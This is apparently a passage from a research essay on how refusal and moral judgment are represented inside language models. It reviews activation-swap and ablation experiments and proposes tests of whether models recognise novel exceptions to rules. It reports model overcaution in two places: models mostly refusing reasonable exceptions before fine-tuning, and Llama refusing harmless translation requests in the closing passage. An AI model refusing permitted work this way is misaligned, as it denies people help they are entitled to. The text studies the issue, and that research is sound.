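Reblitz-Richardson uses pairs of requests that have similar wording but deserve opposite moral verdicts. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling an employer's money, and its twin for help managing the money honestly. The experiment runs OLMo-3 on one request, replaces activations with those from its twin, and measures the amounts of the refusal direction and a judgment direction at the last token before the reply. The judgment direction separates the model's state before an approving moral verdict from its state before a disapproving one.

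A full swap shows only that the difference between the requests matters. To find out which part of that difference matters, Reblitz-Richardson confines the swap to a moral subspace, the set of all vectors made by adding multiples of a few moral directions. These directions come from three datasets of stories, fables and everyday moral judgments. For each dataset, Reblitz-Richardson subtracts the model's average activation on neutral text from its average on moral text. For example, a moral sentence might describe a woman who returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake, while its neutral partner describes a woman who counts her change.

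If h_A and h_B are the activations for the two requests, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, the restricted swap is

> h_A → h_A + P(h_B − h_A)

Everything about request A outside the subspace stays as it was. The transfer is the change this swap produces, divided by the change a full swap produces. A transfer of 0.25 means that this part of the difference reproduces a quarter of the full effect. The first 23 pairs gave these results for refusal:

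| What the experiment swapped | Change in the refusal signal | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.083 | 1 |
| The three moral directions | −0.028 | 0.34 |
| A single harm direction | −0.026 | 0.31 |
| Everything except the three moral directions | −0.064 | 0.76 |
| Three random directions | −0.0005 | 0.01 |

The moral subspace affects refusal, while random directions have almost no effect. But a single harm direction has nearly the same effect as the whole subspace. When Reblitz-Richardson removed that direction from the subspace, the remainder still moved the refusal signal about half as much as the full subspace did. This remaining effect was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, although its confidence interval excluded zero.

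### From one direction to sixteen

Three directions may be too few to capture the moral content that the refusal decision reads. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built a larger set from the differences between paired moral and neutral texts, and ranked the directions by how much of the variation in those differences each one explains. The experiment swapped the first 1, 3, 8 and 16 directions and added 19 new pairs, for a total of 42.

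| Directions swapped | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal, all 42 pairs (95% interval) | Original 23 | New 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 |

More of the effect on judgment transfers each time the moral subspace is enlarged, but transfer to refusal stops rising after three directions, at a level close to the 0.33 that the single harm direction achieves on the same 42 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal depends on a harm signal and little else of the model's moral content. Refusal transfer could also level off if directions 4 to 16 were just noise, but the judgment results show that these directions carry information the model uses for judgment.

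The top row shows that measuring variation is not enough to identify a mechanism. The first direction explains the most variation between moral and neutral text and is the closest of the sixteen to the harm direction, but swapping it alone changes almost nothing.

Reblitz-Richardson summarises the sweep in a formula with one adjustable number, a ceiling c:

> transfer to refusal ≈ the smaller of c and the transfer to judgment

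With c = 0.25 this fits all four points closely. But three of the points are nearly equal, so any curve that rises once and levels off would fit about as well.

### How much the sweep establishes

The claim that refusal depends on harm leaves most of the effect unexplained. A single harm direction reproduces a third of the full swap's effect, and about three quarters of the full effect comes from outside the sixteen moral directions. The unexplained part might come from other aspects of harm, the topic of the request, or particular words such as "embezzle". It might also come from facts that bear on what the model should do but would not show up in a contrast between moral and neutral text. For example, "He described the illness in his published memoir" gives the model a good reason to answer, although it is not a moral sentence.

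The choice of pairs limits the conclusion further. A request to embezzle money and a request to manage it honestly differ mainly in harm, so it is unsurprising that a harm direction accounts for much of the effect on refusal. The pairs don't, for example, vary consent while keeping the harmful or private content fixed, so a refusal mechanism could respond strongly to consent and still produce the numbers in the table. The sweep supports the narrower claim that, when requests differ in harmfulness, the extra moral directions that affect OLMo-3's judgment do not increase the effect on its refusal.

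Even this claim rests on a small sample. Using the three-direction subspace from the first experiment, Reblitz-Richardson estimates the difference between the two transfers at 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. About 140 pairs would be needed to settle it. At 8 and 16 directions, the judgment figures lie well above the refusal intervals, but the judgment figures are also uncertain, and the paper gives no interval for the gap at those sizes. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the refusal measurement on the 19 new pairs, but not the judgment one, and the results from those pairs alone were inconclusive.

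Ablation, however, gives some evidence that the refusal decision may depend on something the model also uses for moral judgment. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction from one layer of OLMo-3, the model refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. Twelve answers changed to refusals and none changed the other way, while removing random directions changed nothing. Alternatively, the judgment direction may overlap with some other part of the refusal mechanism. Removing the refusal direction in the same way also raised refusals, to 78, by changing 33 answers to refusals and 17 to compliance. That increase is a reason not to put much weight on either result.

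*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a companion methods paper by the same author, reports that results from 11 pairs first suggested that refusal reads features outside the moral subspace. With 23 pairs, the conclusion changed to weaker transfer for refusal than for judgment. After the sweep, the harm ceiling replaced that conclusion. The author recorded each change publicly, which makes it easier to judge how much the final interpretation depends on the data. But both papers are preprints by one person, and nobody outside that research program has replicated the result.

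### Llama reads more broadly

The result was different in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The moral subspace transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, so the gap nearly disappears. The single harm direction transferred 0.59. Reblitz-Richardson made these measurements at layer 12 of 32 because Llama's decision no longer responds properly to the swap by layer 16, the layer used for the OLMo-3 sweep.

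OLMo-3 looks less distinctive at layer 12 than in the main sweep. Its refusal transfer at layer 12 is 0.43 and its judgment transfer is 0.53, a gap of only 0.10. Llama's refusal transfer, 0.85, is still about twice OLMo-3's, but much of the main sweep's contrast between 0.24 and 0.66 depends on the layer. Llama's refusal also responds strongly to the single harm direction, so the evidence suggests that it reads moral content in addition to harm.

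The additional moral directions could represent other kinds of harm. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built a four-direction harm subspace from requests of increasing severity. It captured 21% of the moral content that drives Llama's refusals, while a subspace built the same way from positive and negative sentiment captured 24%. Neither harm nor sentiment, measured this way, accounts for most of that content.

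Ablating the refusal direction also affected Llama differently from OLMo-3. In OLMo-3, it eliminated refusals and changed judgment accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79. In Llama, it only reduced refusals from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on a test of 48 moral choices fell from 0.75 to 0.604, or from 36 correct answers to 29. Ablating random directions of the same size left Llama's accuracy at about 0.747. Ablating the refusal direction at half strength lowered accuracy by 0.083, although Llama refused as often as before.

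The ablation shows that Llama's moral judgment depends on something along its refusal direction. It does not show that refusal depends on moral judgment, because both could depend on the same component. The swap at layer 12 is more direct evidence that refusal depends on moral content, and the ablation result is what we would expect if it does.

The angle between the refusal and judgment output directions is a poor guide to what the refusal decision reads in these models, because two decisions can read the same information and write their results to different directions. At the last token before the reply, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama. The directions are almost at right angles in both models, yet refusal appears to read broad moral content only in Llama.

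That last token is a difficult place to measure overlap for another reason. The participation ratio estimates how many independent dimensions a set of activations occupies. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along its main axes, the ratio is

> (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

The ratio equals 10 when ten axes have equal variance and the others have none. In OLMo-3 it is 14.7 at this token, although each vector has 4,096 numbers. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured how well each moral direction lined up with the other moral directions at the same token. The scores were between 0.40 and 0.47, while five percent of random directions drawn to match the activations scored above 0.557. Because the test can't distinguish known moral directions from random ones, it can't show that refusal lacks moral content, and the evidence has to come from the swaps.

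### When the decision becomes fixed

Whether a reason can change a decision depends on timing as well as breadth. All the words of a message are available to a model from the first layer, but it may take many layers to compute what they imply. In the memoir example, the network has to infer that a published account makes the diagnosis public, and that this weakens the privacy-based reason to withhold it. If the network reaches that conclusion at layer 20 but fixes the decision at layer 14, it will refuse anyway.

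Reblitz-Richardson makes the same swap at different layers to estimate when a decision becomes fixed. The swap either adds harmful content to a harmless request or removes it from a harmful one. In Llama, removing harmful content lowered the refusal signal by 0.12 at layer 8, 0.11 at layer 12 and 0.20 at layer 14. At layer 16 the average change was only 0.014, and the signal moved in the wrong direction for about half the pairs. In OLMo-3, the change at layer 16 was still 0.62. Reblitz-Richardson describes Llama's commitment as early and OLMo-3's as late.

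A refusal decision made early can still change later. Adding harmful content to Llama at layer 16 still raised the refusal signal by 0.142. But a moral default must allow change in the other direction, because an exception has to turn a refusal into compliance. If later information could only push the decision toward refusal, it would miss any exception the model detected late.

Two measurement problems could have produced a similar pattern. In the first Llama pairs, the model already refused the harmful request nearly every time, and the swap moved the refusal signal erratically. Reblitz-Richardson therefore used 36 new pairs that the model refused between 40% and 70% of the time. The second problem was the choice of layer. At layer 16, Llama responded much more to added harm than to removed harm, as if refusal were easier to trigger than to reverse. At layer 12, this asymmetry disappeared.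 A researcher who tested exceptions only at layer 16 could wrongly conclude that Llama never responds to them.

Qwen2.5-7B's refusals depend on more than the single harm direction. Swapping that direction alone gave a transfer of 0.38, compared with 0.54 for a broader swap. The gap between its refusal and judgment transfers was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, so it is unclear from the 19 pairs tested whether Qwen resembles OLMo-3 or Llama. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, has a refusal direction that aligns better with harm than with other moral content. This evidence is correlational because Reblitz-Richardson has not run the swap on this model. In small tests, GPT-OSS's own reasoning could change its decision from refusing to complying or the reverse.

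| Model | What refusal reads | When the decision becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Mainly harm, among the moral content tested | Late |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than one harm direction, otherwise indeterminate | Still changes both ways at the middle layer tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Early |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm, on correlational evidence | Reversible during its reasoning |

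A reversible decision gives the model more time to discover an exception, but also more time to be swayed by a bad argument. If any fluent caller can talk a doctor into disclosing a diagnosis, the doctor is not recognising exceptions to confidentiality. Reversibility therefore helps with open-ended reach only if good reasons change the decision more reliably than bad ones, and the tests on GPT-OSS did not compare the two.

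Reblitz-Richardson hypothesizes that models with narrow refusals keep their decisions open for longer, but only three resolved cases support this. The models in the table also differ in training data, size, tokenizer and whether they write out their reasoning, and any of these could explain the pattern. A better test would train one copy of a single model to reason before answering and compare it with the original.

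### Why broad reading is not enough

Open-ended reach requires the model to respond to many kinds of facts somewhere between the request and the decision. If the whole route responds only to a fixed kind of harm cue, two requests with the same cue get the same treatment, however else they differ. The refusal mechanism itself could still read only OLMo-3's harm signal, provided that signal depends on many facts about the request. Mr Hale's consent could then lower the signal before the refusal mechanism reads it. A researcher can check this by adding his consent to a request and measuring the harm signal. If the signal doesn't change, and consent has no other route to the decision, the model can't treat consent as an exception.

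Broad reading is also compatible with a fixed list. Suppose a network computes sixteen moral features, m₁ to m₁₆, and adds them up with fixed weights:

> L = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + ... + w₁₆m₁₆

Swapping more of these features would transfer more of the effect on refusal, as in Llama. But the network is still a weighted checklist, so it could fail to account for the memoir and accept Mr Hale's consent to a change of diet. Counting directions can't show whether a model relates each fact to what the rule protects. Researchers would need to test that with exceptions that are new to the model.

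If the refusal decision depends on moral content in general, rather than only on harm, false exceptions can become more persuasive. When a request for the diagnosis includes a paragraph about kindness, loyalty and trust, the model may become more likely to disclose the diagnosis because the request sounds conscientious. That paragraph would not affect a decision that depends only on harm.

### Moral content, moral wording and moral reasoning

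Whether Llama's refusals depend on moral content also depends on whether the moral subspace represents morality specifically. It might instead represent evaluation in general, because moral texts describe conduct that people judge, such as returning extra change, while neutral texts describe conduct that they usually don't, such as counting one's change. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, separated these possibilities with 227 pairs of short phrases, tested on 14 models. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in prudence, etiquette, aesthetic quality or the use of evidence, such as verifying or trusting a surprising statistic. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs.

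Liga and colleagues found the ten attention heads in each model that most distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. They then patched each head's output between the two versions in each new pair. The heads' share of the total effect was about the same for moral pairs as for the other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Heads that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones therefore seem to be involved in evaluation more generally.

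Many learned features followed the prompt's wording. In one small Llama model, a group of "moral" features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts that ended in "morally". When Liga and colleagues replaced that word with "typically", the average fell to 0.007. Ending neutral prompts in "morally" raised the average from 0.001 to 0.096. The models also represent which standard is in question, but removing the direction that carries this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

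Reblitz-Richardson's datasets do not depend on the word "morally" in this way, so the second problem may not apply to the moral subspace, but the first might. If the subspace mostly represents evaluation of conduct, then Llama's refusals may respond to whether a request seems bad in any way, including bad manners. Repeating the sweep with a subspace for etiquette or prudence would test this.

Changes to the circumstances of a moral choice more closely resemble the exceptions that matter for a default. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, and varied the descriptions. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or friends. Most of the resulting shifts were toward the rule-breaking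 option, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

These shifts do not establish that the models recognised exceptions. Sauter and Schirmer kept the consequences the same across versions, so "terrified screams" can add emotional force without adding a new fact. A close relationship may be a genuine reason to help someone, though philosophers disagree about how much it can justify. The experiment also didn't test morally irrelevant changes, so any added detail might have caused some of the shift.

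Sauter and Schirmer then looked for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that might explain these shifts. They subtracted activations on the original dilemma from activations on the altered one, and gave more weight to cases where the change made the model favour breaking the rule. Adding the resulting vector strengthened the effect of context, and subtracting the vector weakened or reversed that effect. But because the weighting selects for whatever accompanies a rule-breaking answer, the vector could represent either the relevance of the new circumstances or just a push towards the rule-breaking option. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separable directions for different kinds of moral concern and shows that steering along them changes moral answers. As with refusal, neither steering result shows that models ordinarily rely on these directions.

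The same problem arises when models reason in several written steps. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral questions in four steps. They used another model to score how far each step relied on each of five ethical frameworks, based on duties, consequences, character and two kinds of social agreement. In the three models they analysed most closely, the main framework changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. For example, a doctor reasoning about confidentiality might start with her duty to the patient and then turn to the danger he poses. Such a change could be either a response to a defeater or a habit of mentioning several theories. All three models moved towards consequences at the third step, where they were prompted to consider "multiple perspectives".

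Huang and colleagues trained probes that predict the mix of frameworks from a model's activations. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B. They then steered both models during their reasoning. Steering strengthened the relationship between sticking to one framework and answering correctly in Qwen but eliminated it in Llama, a difference that the probes alone would not have predicted.

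In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the most active neurons on 54 moral prompts, without intervening on the model, and interpreted them using descriptions written by another AI system. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, whatever the type of prompt. The first such neuron typically ranked third on variations of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five, and ninth on the other prompts. Neurons associated with the setting, such as levers and switches, also ranked highly in some cases.

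Dasdan and colleagues note that a highly ranked neuron may not affect the verdict, and that ethics may matter a good deal even when the percentage is low, because neurons with unrelated descriptions may take part in moral reasoning. They suspect that a prompt's surface vocabulary determines which features are most prominent in the computation. To rule out the worrying version of this, they propose a criterion called "mechanistic alignment", which requires that ethically relevant features cause the verdict and continue to do so when the wording and setting change. For Mr Hale, the information that he has agreed to the release should affect the decision regardless of whether the message mentions a signed form or a nod, or whether the person asking works in a hospital or a bus depot.

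## Testing exceptions the model has not met

Suppose a model refuses to disclose Mr Hale's diagnosis, but discloses it if he consents, or if he is unconscious and a paramedic needs to know. It may have learned only those two exceptions. To test whether the range of exceptions it accepts is open-ended, a researcher should give it a good reason of a kind it never learned to treat as an exception, along with some bad reasons that sound just as convincing.

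### Holding out a family of exceptions

An exception family is a set of facts that defeat a rule for the same reason. For the patient rule, one family could be consent, given by a signed form, a nod or a recorded message. Another could be emergency, such as when a patient has collapsed or is having a seizure. The researcher trains a model on both families and keeps a third, publication, out of the training data. Publication is an exception because withholding the diagnosis protects very little if Mr Hale has already described his illness in a memoir, a radio interview or a public blog.

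To test an exception the model has not met, the experimenter has to hold out the whole family of examples. If publication is the exception, and the training data mention a memoir while the test mentions a radio interview, a correct answer shows only that the model can handle new wording. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) applies this principle to abstract rules about sets of objects. In one experiment, a language model was fine-tuned on 92 of 112 rules and tested on the remaining 20, then on two more rules built from concepts that none of the 112 used, such as having the minority colour. Holding out publication is more like testing on the 20 rules than on the last two, since a model that has learned about consent already has some concept of private information.

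Every real exception needs a false one in nearly the same words:

| Family | Real exception | False exception |
|---|---|---|
| Consent (in training) | He has consented to the release of his diagnosis | He has consented to a change of diet |
| Emergency (in training) | He has collapsed, and the paramedic treating him is asking | His neighbour has collapsed, and the paramedic treating her is asking |
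| Publication (held out) | He described his illness in his published memoir | He described his bus route in his published memoir |

The training data should include the false exceptions for consent and emergency. Otherwise the model could learn to disclose whenever a message contains an extra sentence. The researcher also adds irrelevant facts, such as "He drives the number 12 bus", because any added sentence may shift the refusal log-odds a little, and she needs to measure that shift.

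She can then subtract the log-odds for the real exception from the log-odds for its false twin:

> S = L(false) − L(real)

In the toy network with disabling exceptions, open-ended reach gives S = 3 − (−3) = 6 for publication. If the network instead uses a fixed list with no entry for publication, it refuses both messages, so S = 3 − 3 = 0. If the list contains the crude cue "published", the network answers both messages and S is again 0. These two failures have the same S but very different log-odds, so she should report both log-odds as well as S.

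Holding out only publication is a fairly easy test because publication resembles consent. In both cases, Mr Hale has chosen to let other people know. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with emergency held out, since Mr Hale has made no such choice when he has collapsed.

### Whether the new exception takes the old route

If the model passes, she can use consent and emergency messages alone to look for a component that carries the familiar exceptions. If replacing one component's activation with its value from an ordinary request makes the model refuse again in both families, she makes the same replacement in a publication message. If the log-odds return to +3, the new exception was acting through the component that carries the old ones. If they stay at −3, either the publication exception acts through a different part of the model or a backup has taken over.

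She can also run this test on a large model whose training data nobody controls, by leaving cases of publication out of her search for the component instead of out of the training data. The training data may contain the exception many times, but she has not chosen the component for its ability to handle publication.

Every helpful answer might require the component, so she removes it while the model answers a request for a soup recipe. If the model now refuses, the component is part of the machinery for complying, and removing it would restore refusal for publication whatever the model understood about memoirs. She should also insert the component's activation from a publication message into an ordinary request. If that activation carries the exception, the model should disclose the diagnosis.

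Every cue on a gated classifier's list acts through the same gate, so finding a component that consent and emergency share does not show that the model can recognize exceptions outside the list. Publication can provide that evidence because it is not on the list. If publication operates the gate and its false counterpart does not, an earlier part of the network has identified the memoir as relevant.

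Separate components don't show that the model has a fixed list of exceptions, either. A network may need different mechanisms to correctly handle consent, which should disable the duty of confidentiality, and an emergency, which should outweigh it. Publication removes the privacy-based reason for confidentiality much as consent does, so it is fairer to compare publication with consent than with an emergency.

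### Why novelty is hard to certify

The training data of a model trained on most public text probably includes discussions of the publication exception. Medical ethics textbooks, court judgments and internet forums all discuss whether information stays confidential after the person it describes has made it public. Searching the training data for "memoir" and "diagnosis" would miss most of these passages, as well as discussions of the same idea applied to trade secrets.

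It is much easier to confirm that a word is new to a model than that a reason is. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how the open model GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns. They generated 50 nonsense adjectives for each of four endings, such as "cormasive" for "-ive", and confirmed that neither the adjective nor either of its possible nouns occurred in the Pile, the public text collection GPT-J was trained on. No such search can confirm that a reason is absent, because the same reason can be worded in endlessly many ways.

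To test a model on exceptions it has not met, it helps more to invent the rule than to invent the exception. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early test of this kind, MoralExceptQA, built from 148 short stories about three rules. Two are the familiar rules against cutting in line and interfering with other people's property. The third is an imaginary summer camp's ban on cannonballing into the pool. In some stories the ban is meant to protect artwork from splashes, and in others it is meant to protect children in the art tent from noise.

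The stories contain good and bad reasons for breaking each rule. About 88% of people said that a diabetic who urgently needs sugar may order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone skip a queue because their flight leaves in three hours. In one camp story, a girl is so small that her cannonball doesn't make a loud noise, though it still makes a big splash. When the rule against cannonballs was meant to protect the artwork from splashes, 32% of people thought she could do one. Her size would have been a good reason to let her if the rule had been meant to prevent noise.

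This suggests a stricter kind of false exception, in which the stated fact stays the same but the purpose of the rule changes. Suppose an invented rule bans flowers from Ward 6, and a visitor brings silk flowers in a glass vase. The silk flowers are an exception if the rule exists because pollen harms the patients, but not if it exists because vases fall onto the equipment. A model that relies on a cue for silk flowers would give the same answer in both cases. A fixed list of exceptions would need an entry for each pairing of a fact with a purpose to pass, and the researcher can keep inventing new pairings.

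The model has still read, somewhere, that a rule needn't apply when nothing it protects is at stake. But if it applies this general idea correctly to new rules, it has the open-ended reach that the test is meant to detect. Reusing old questions is a more serious problem. Jin and colleagues put their stories online in 2022, so later models may have trained on them. In their main result, a prompt for step-by-step moral reasoning beat existing language models by 6.2% on a standard accuracy score, but this is now mostly of historical interest.

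### Small models with known data

A researcher who fine-tunes a small model can list every exception in the fine-tuning data, vary how many there are, and repeat the training with a different family of exceptions held out. If she also trains the model from scratch, she knows all the data it was trained on.

Too many exceptions can stop the model from learning the rule. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) reports training runs of BabyBERTa, a small language model, with different proportions of exceptions to a simple rule. When every example followed the rule, 400 examples were enough for better-than-chance performance on new sentences. Accuracy declined as the proportion of exceptions rose, with no sharp threshold. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) studies learners that have to infer an ordering, for instance that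 A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C, while memorising some pairs that violate it. Its theory predicts that the exceptions make generalising much harder, and experiments on fine-tuned language models support it. Before testing publication, the researcher should check that her model still refuses new ordinary requests for medical details, because a model that has lost the default would seem to accept every exception.

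She also needs to know how far a learned exception spreads. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied verbs such as "donate". English speakers can say "gave the library the books", but "donated the library the books" sounds wrong. Nobody teaches children this exception. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on sentences with ten such verbs and measured how much more surprising the unusual form was to the model than the usual one.

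Tripling the frequency of the usual form widened the gap by 0.73 bits per word, and tripling the frequency of the unusual form narrowed it by 0.29. Both effects held across five repetitions of the training. The difference in size might mean that exposure to the usual form blocks the alternative, but as the paper acknowledges, the model's original training may also have favored the usual forms. Other verbs hardly changed (0.02 bits). If moral exceptions behaved like this, a model trained on signed forms would become more likely to disclose after a signed form but not after a nod. Guo and colleagues did not look inside the model, so their results don't show which components changed.

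Fine-tuning may also make a model look less capable than it is. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models usually generalised more flexibly from the prompt. If a fine-tuned model rejects the publication exception, the researcher should therefore put the consent and emergency examples into the original model's prompt and test it again. If the original model accepts the exception, that would suggest that the model can make the inference and that the fine-tuning was too narrow.

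### Irrelevant facts and other people's exceptions

Handling exceptions well requires both recognising new reasons and ignoring facts that don't matter, and the second ability is easier to test. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 with yes-or-no questions about 20 patterns of default reasoning. In one pattern, an added fact doesn't change the conclusion. For example, if birds fly, and Tweety is a bird and a sparrow, it's reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies. On average, the models answered such questions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

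Another pattern tests what the paper calls a "disabled default". The default is that heavy blocks are on the table, A and B are heavy blocks, and A may be an exception. The correct conclusion is that B is on the table, because A's exception doesn't apply to B. The average score on this pattern was only 62%. The pattern differs from a disabling defeater because nothing disables the default for B. In the medical example, Ms Ortiz's consent to the release of her own records should not affect Mr Hale's, so another patient's consent makes a good false exception.

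The best models did far better than these averages. On the 15 patterns that experts agree on, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 96% without examples in the prompt. Adding worked examples raised the score of a small Llama 2 model by 29 points but lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 7, and several of the top models got worse on the disabled default. Without examples, models usually did better on the simplest pattern if "Tweety is a bird" came before "Birds fly", but with examples they often did better if it came after. Neither the examples nor the order changes what follows from the premises. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of the stronger models by 11 points on average, partly because they began treating "birds fly" as a claim about all birds.

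Kirkpatrick and Sterken also replaced the familiar nouns with invented ones such as "zarpies". The models' answers barely changed (the correlation was 0.95), so the models were not relying on facts about birds. But the patterns are standard examples in logic and AI, so they were not new even with invented nouns.

Some of the high scores may also come from a bias toward answering yes. When asked whether Tweety's flying follows deductively from "Birds fly", the models correctly answered no only 25% of the time on the simplest pattern. A model that interprets "Doctors keep diagnoses private" as a claim about every doctor and every diagnosis cannot allow for exceptions. The models tested are old, so the paper is weak evidence about current ones.

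In *ABD* (2026), a benchmark built from small artificial worlds, a model proposes a rule that picks out the exceptions to a default, and the rule is then applied to new worlds. The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of failure. Sometimes the rule no longer fits the facts, and sometimes it fits them only by naming more exceptions than necessary, typically about one more per world than before. A model that refuses after reading about the memoir fails in roughly the first way, and one that accepts the change of diet fails in the second, which a test using only real exceptions would miss.

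### Teaching a model to make exceptions

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) provides the best behavioural evidence that exceptions can carry over to new situations. The study uses ten scenarios, each with a policy and six versions of a case that violates it. In one, a friend asks for flour costing no more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In another, an airline customer with an unchangeable ticket wants to go home and say goodbye to his father. The weakest and strongest versions of his message differ by only a few words, with the father leaving for a holiday in the weakest and entering a hospice in the strongest.

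Each of the 303 human participants saw one randomly chosen version of every scenario. Of those whose flour cost $10.01, 92% said they would buy it. The 13 language models mostly refused to make exceptions, whatever the size of the violation. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on human answers, one scenario at a time. The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

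| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuned on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuned with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

In the last row, a model trained only on scenarios about overpriced flour had to judge scenarios about hospices and torn shirts. Surprisingly, Gemini came closer to human answers on the new scenarios than on the ones it was trained on. The new-scenario results are averaged over several fine-tuned models, which may have hidden some of their individual errors.

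A model could also close the gap by becoming more lenient about everything. To rule this out, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues put the six versions in all 720 possible orders, comparing, say, the models' answers about hospices with people's answers about holidays. The models matched people best when the versions were in their true order, so fine-tuning had not made them equally lenient about every excuse.

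But a uniform change in log-odds can change refusal rates by very different amounts. Suppose that before fine-tuning a model refuses the holiday request with log-odds of 7 and the hospice request with log-odds of 4. Its refusal rates are 99.9% and 98.2%, so it looks completely rigid. If fine-tuning subtracts 5 from both, the rates become 88% and 27%. The model already ranked the two reasons correctly and fine-tuning only weakened its default, but it now seems to have learned that hospices matter. Measuring log-odds before and after fine-tuning would detect this, while the shuffling test would not.

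Both explanations are compatible with genuine sensitivity to reasons, but they differ about where it came from. Under the second, the original model already recognised the better reason, but its default was too strong for that reason to override. The scenarios also don't establish that the exceptions were new to either model, because both had surely been trained on text about hospices and refund policies before fine-tuning.

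### Rules or remembered examples

A model that passes on a held-out family may be comparing the new case with cases it remembers rather than applying a principle. Both explanations predict the same results for regular cases, as Hofmann and colleagues showed with the nouns that GPT-J forms from adjectives. Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" (availability), and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness). Adjectives ending in "-ive" or "-ous" can take either suffix.

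They fitted two simpler models to the words in GPT-J's own training data. One extracts rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits a new word. The other stores every example and chooses the ending whose stored examples are, in total, most similar to the new word. The table shows how often each agreed with GPT-J about the nonsense adjectives, using the versions that count every occurrence of a word:

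| Ending | Rule model | Stored-example model |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 61.3% | 70.3% |

Only the irregular endings separate the two explanations, and only "-ous" does so clearly, since the difference for "-ive" could be chance.

Their second argument uses real words. A rule for "-ish" should apply equally to common and rare adjectives, but GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even for the most regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J has no rule for any of the endings. That may go too far, because a network that applied a rule and also memorized common words would show the same pattern. The result does show that memorization contributes even where a rule would have been enough.

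The same method would work for moral exceptions if the researcher knew the fine-tuning data. She could fit a rule model and a stored-example model to the consent and emergency cases, then test her network on cases where the two models disagree. "He has consented to a change of diet" closely resembles stored cases of consent, so the stored-example model would disclose the diagnosis. The memoir resembles them less, so that model might refuse. A rule based on whether withholding the diagnosis still protects Mr Hale's privacy would refuse in the diet case and disclose in the memoir case. She could also repeat one consent message a thousand times in the training data. Repetition doesn't make consent a better reason to disclose, so if the repeated message strengthens the exception, the network is probably relying on stored examples.

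The contrast becomes less sharp if the network measures similarity by meaning. In both the memoir case and the signed-form case, Mr Hale chose to let other people know, and a network that compares cases in this respect could handle publication without a rule. This fits Dancy's reply about prototypes. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues similarly that language depends on flexible, context-sensitive patterns, with rule-like behaviour as a limiting case. Remembered examples can therefore support an open-ended range of exceptions, provided the network compares cases by what the moral rule protects.

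### A patchwork of exceptions or of errors

Inside a model, a fixed list of exceptions might take the form of a separate mechanism for each one. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found something resembling this in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, a study of over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks harmful. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate an alarming sentence or to say whether its tone was positive or negative. These tasks are plausible exceptions to a rule against discussing dangerous acts, because the user wants help with the sentence, not with what it describes.

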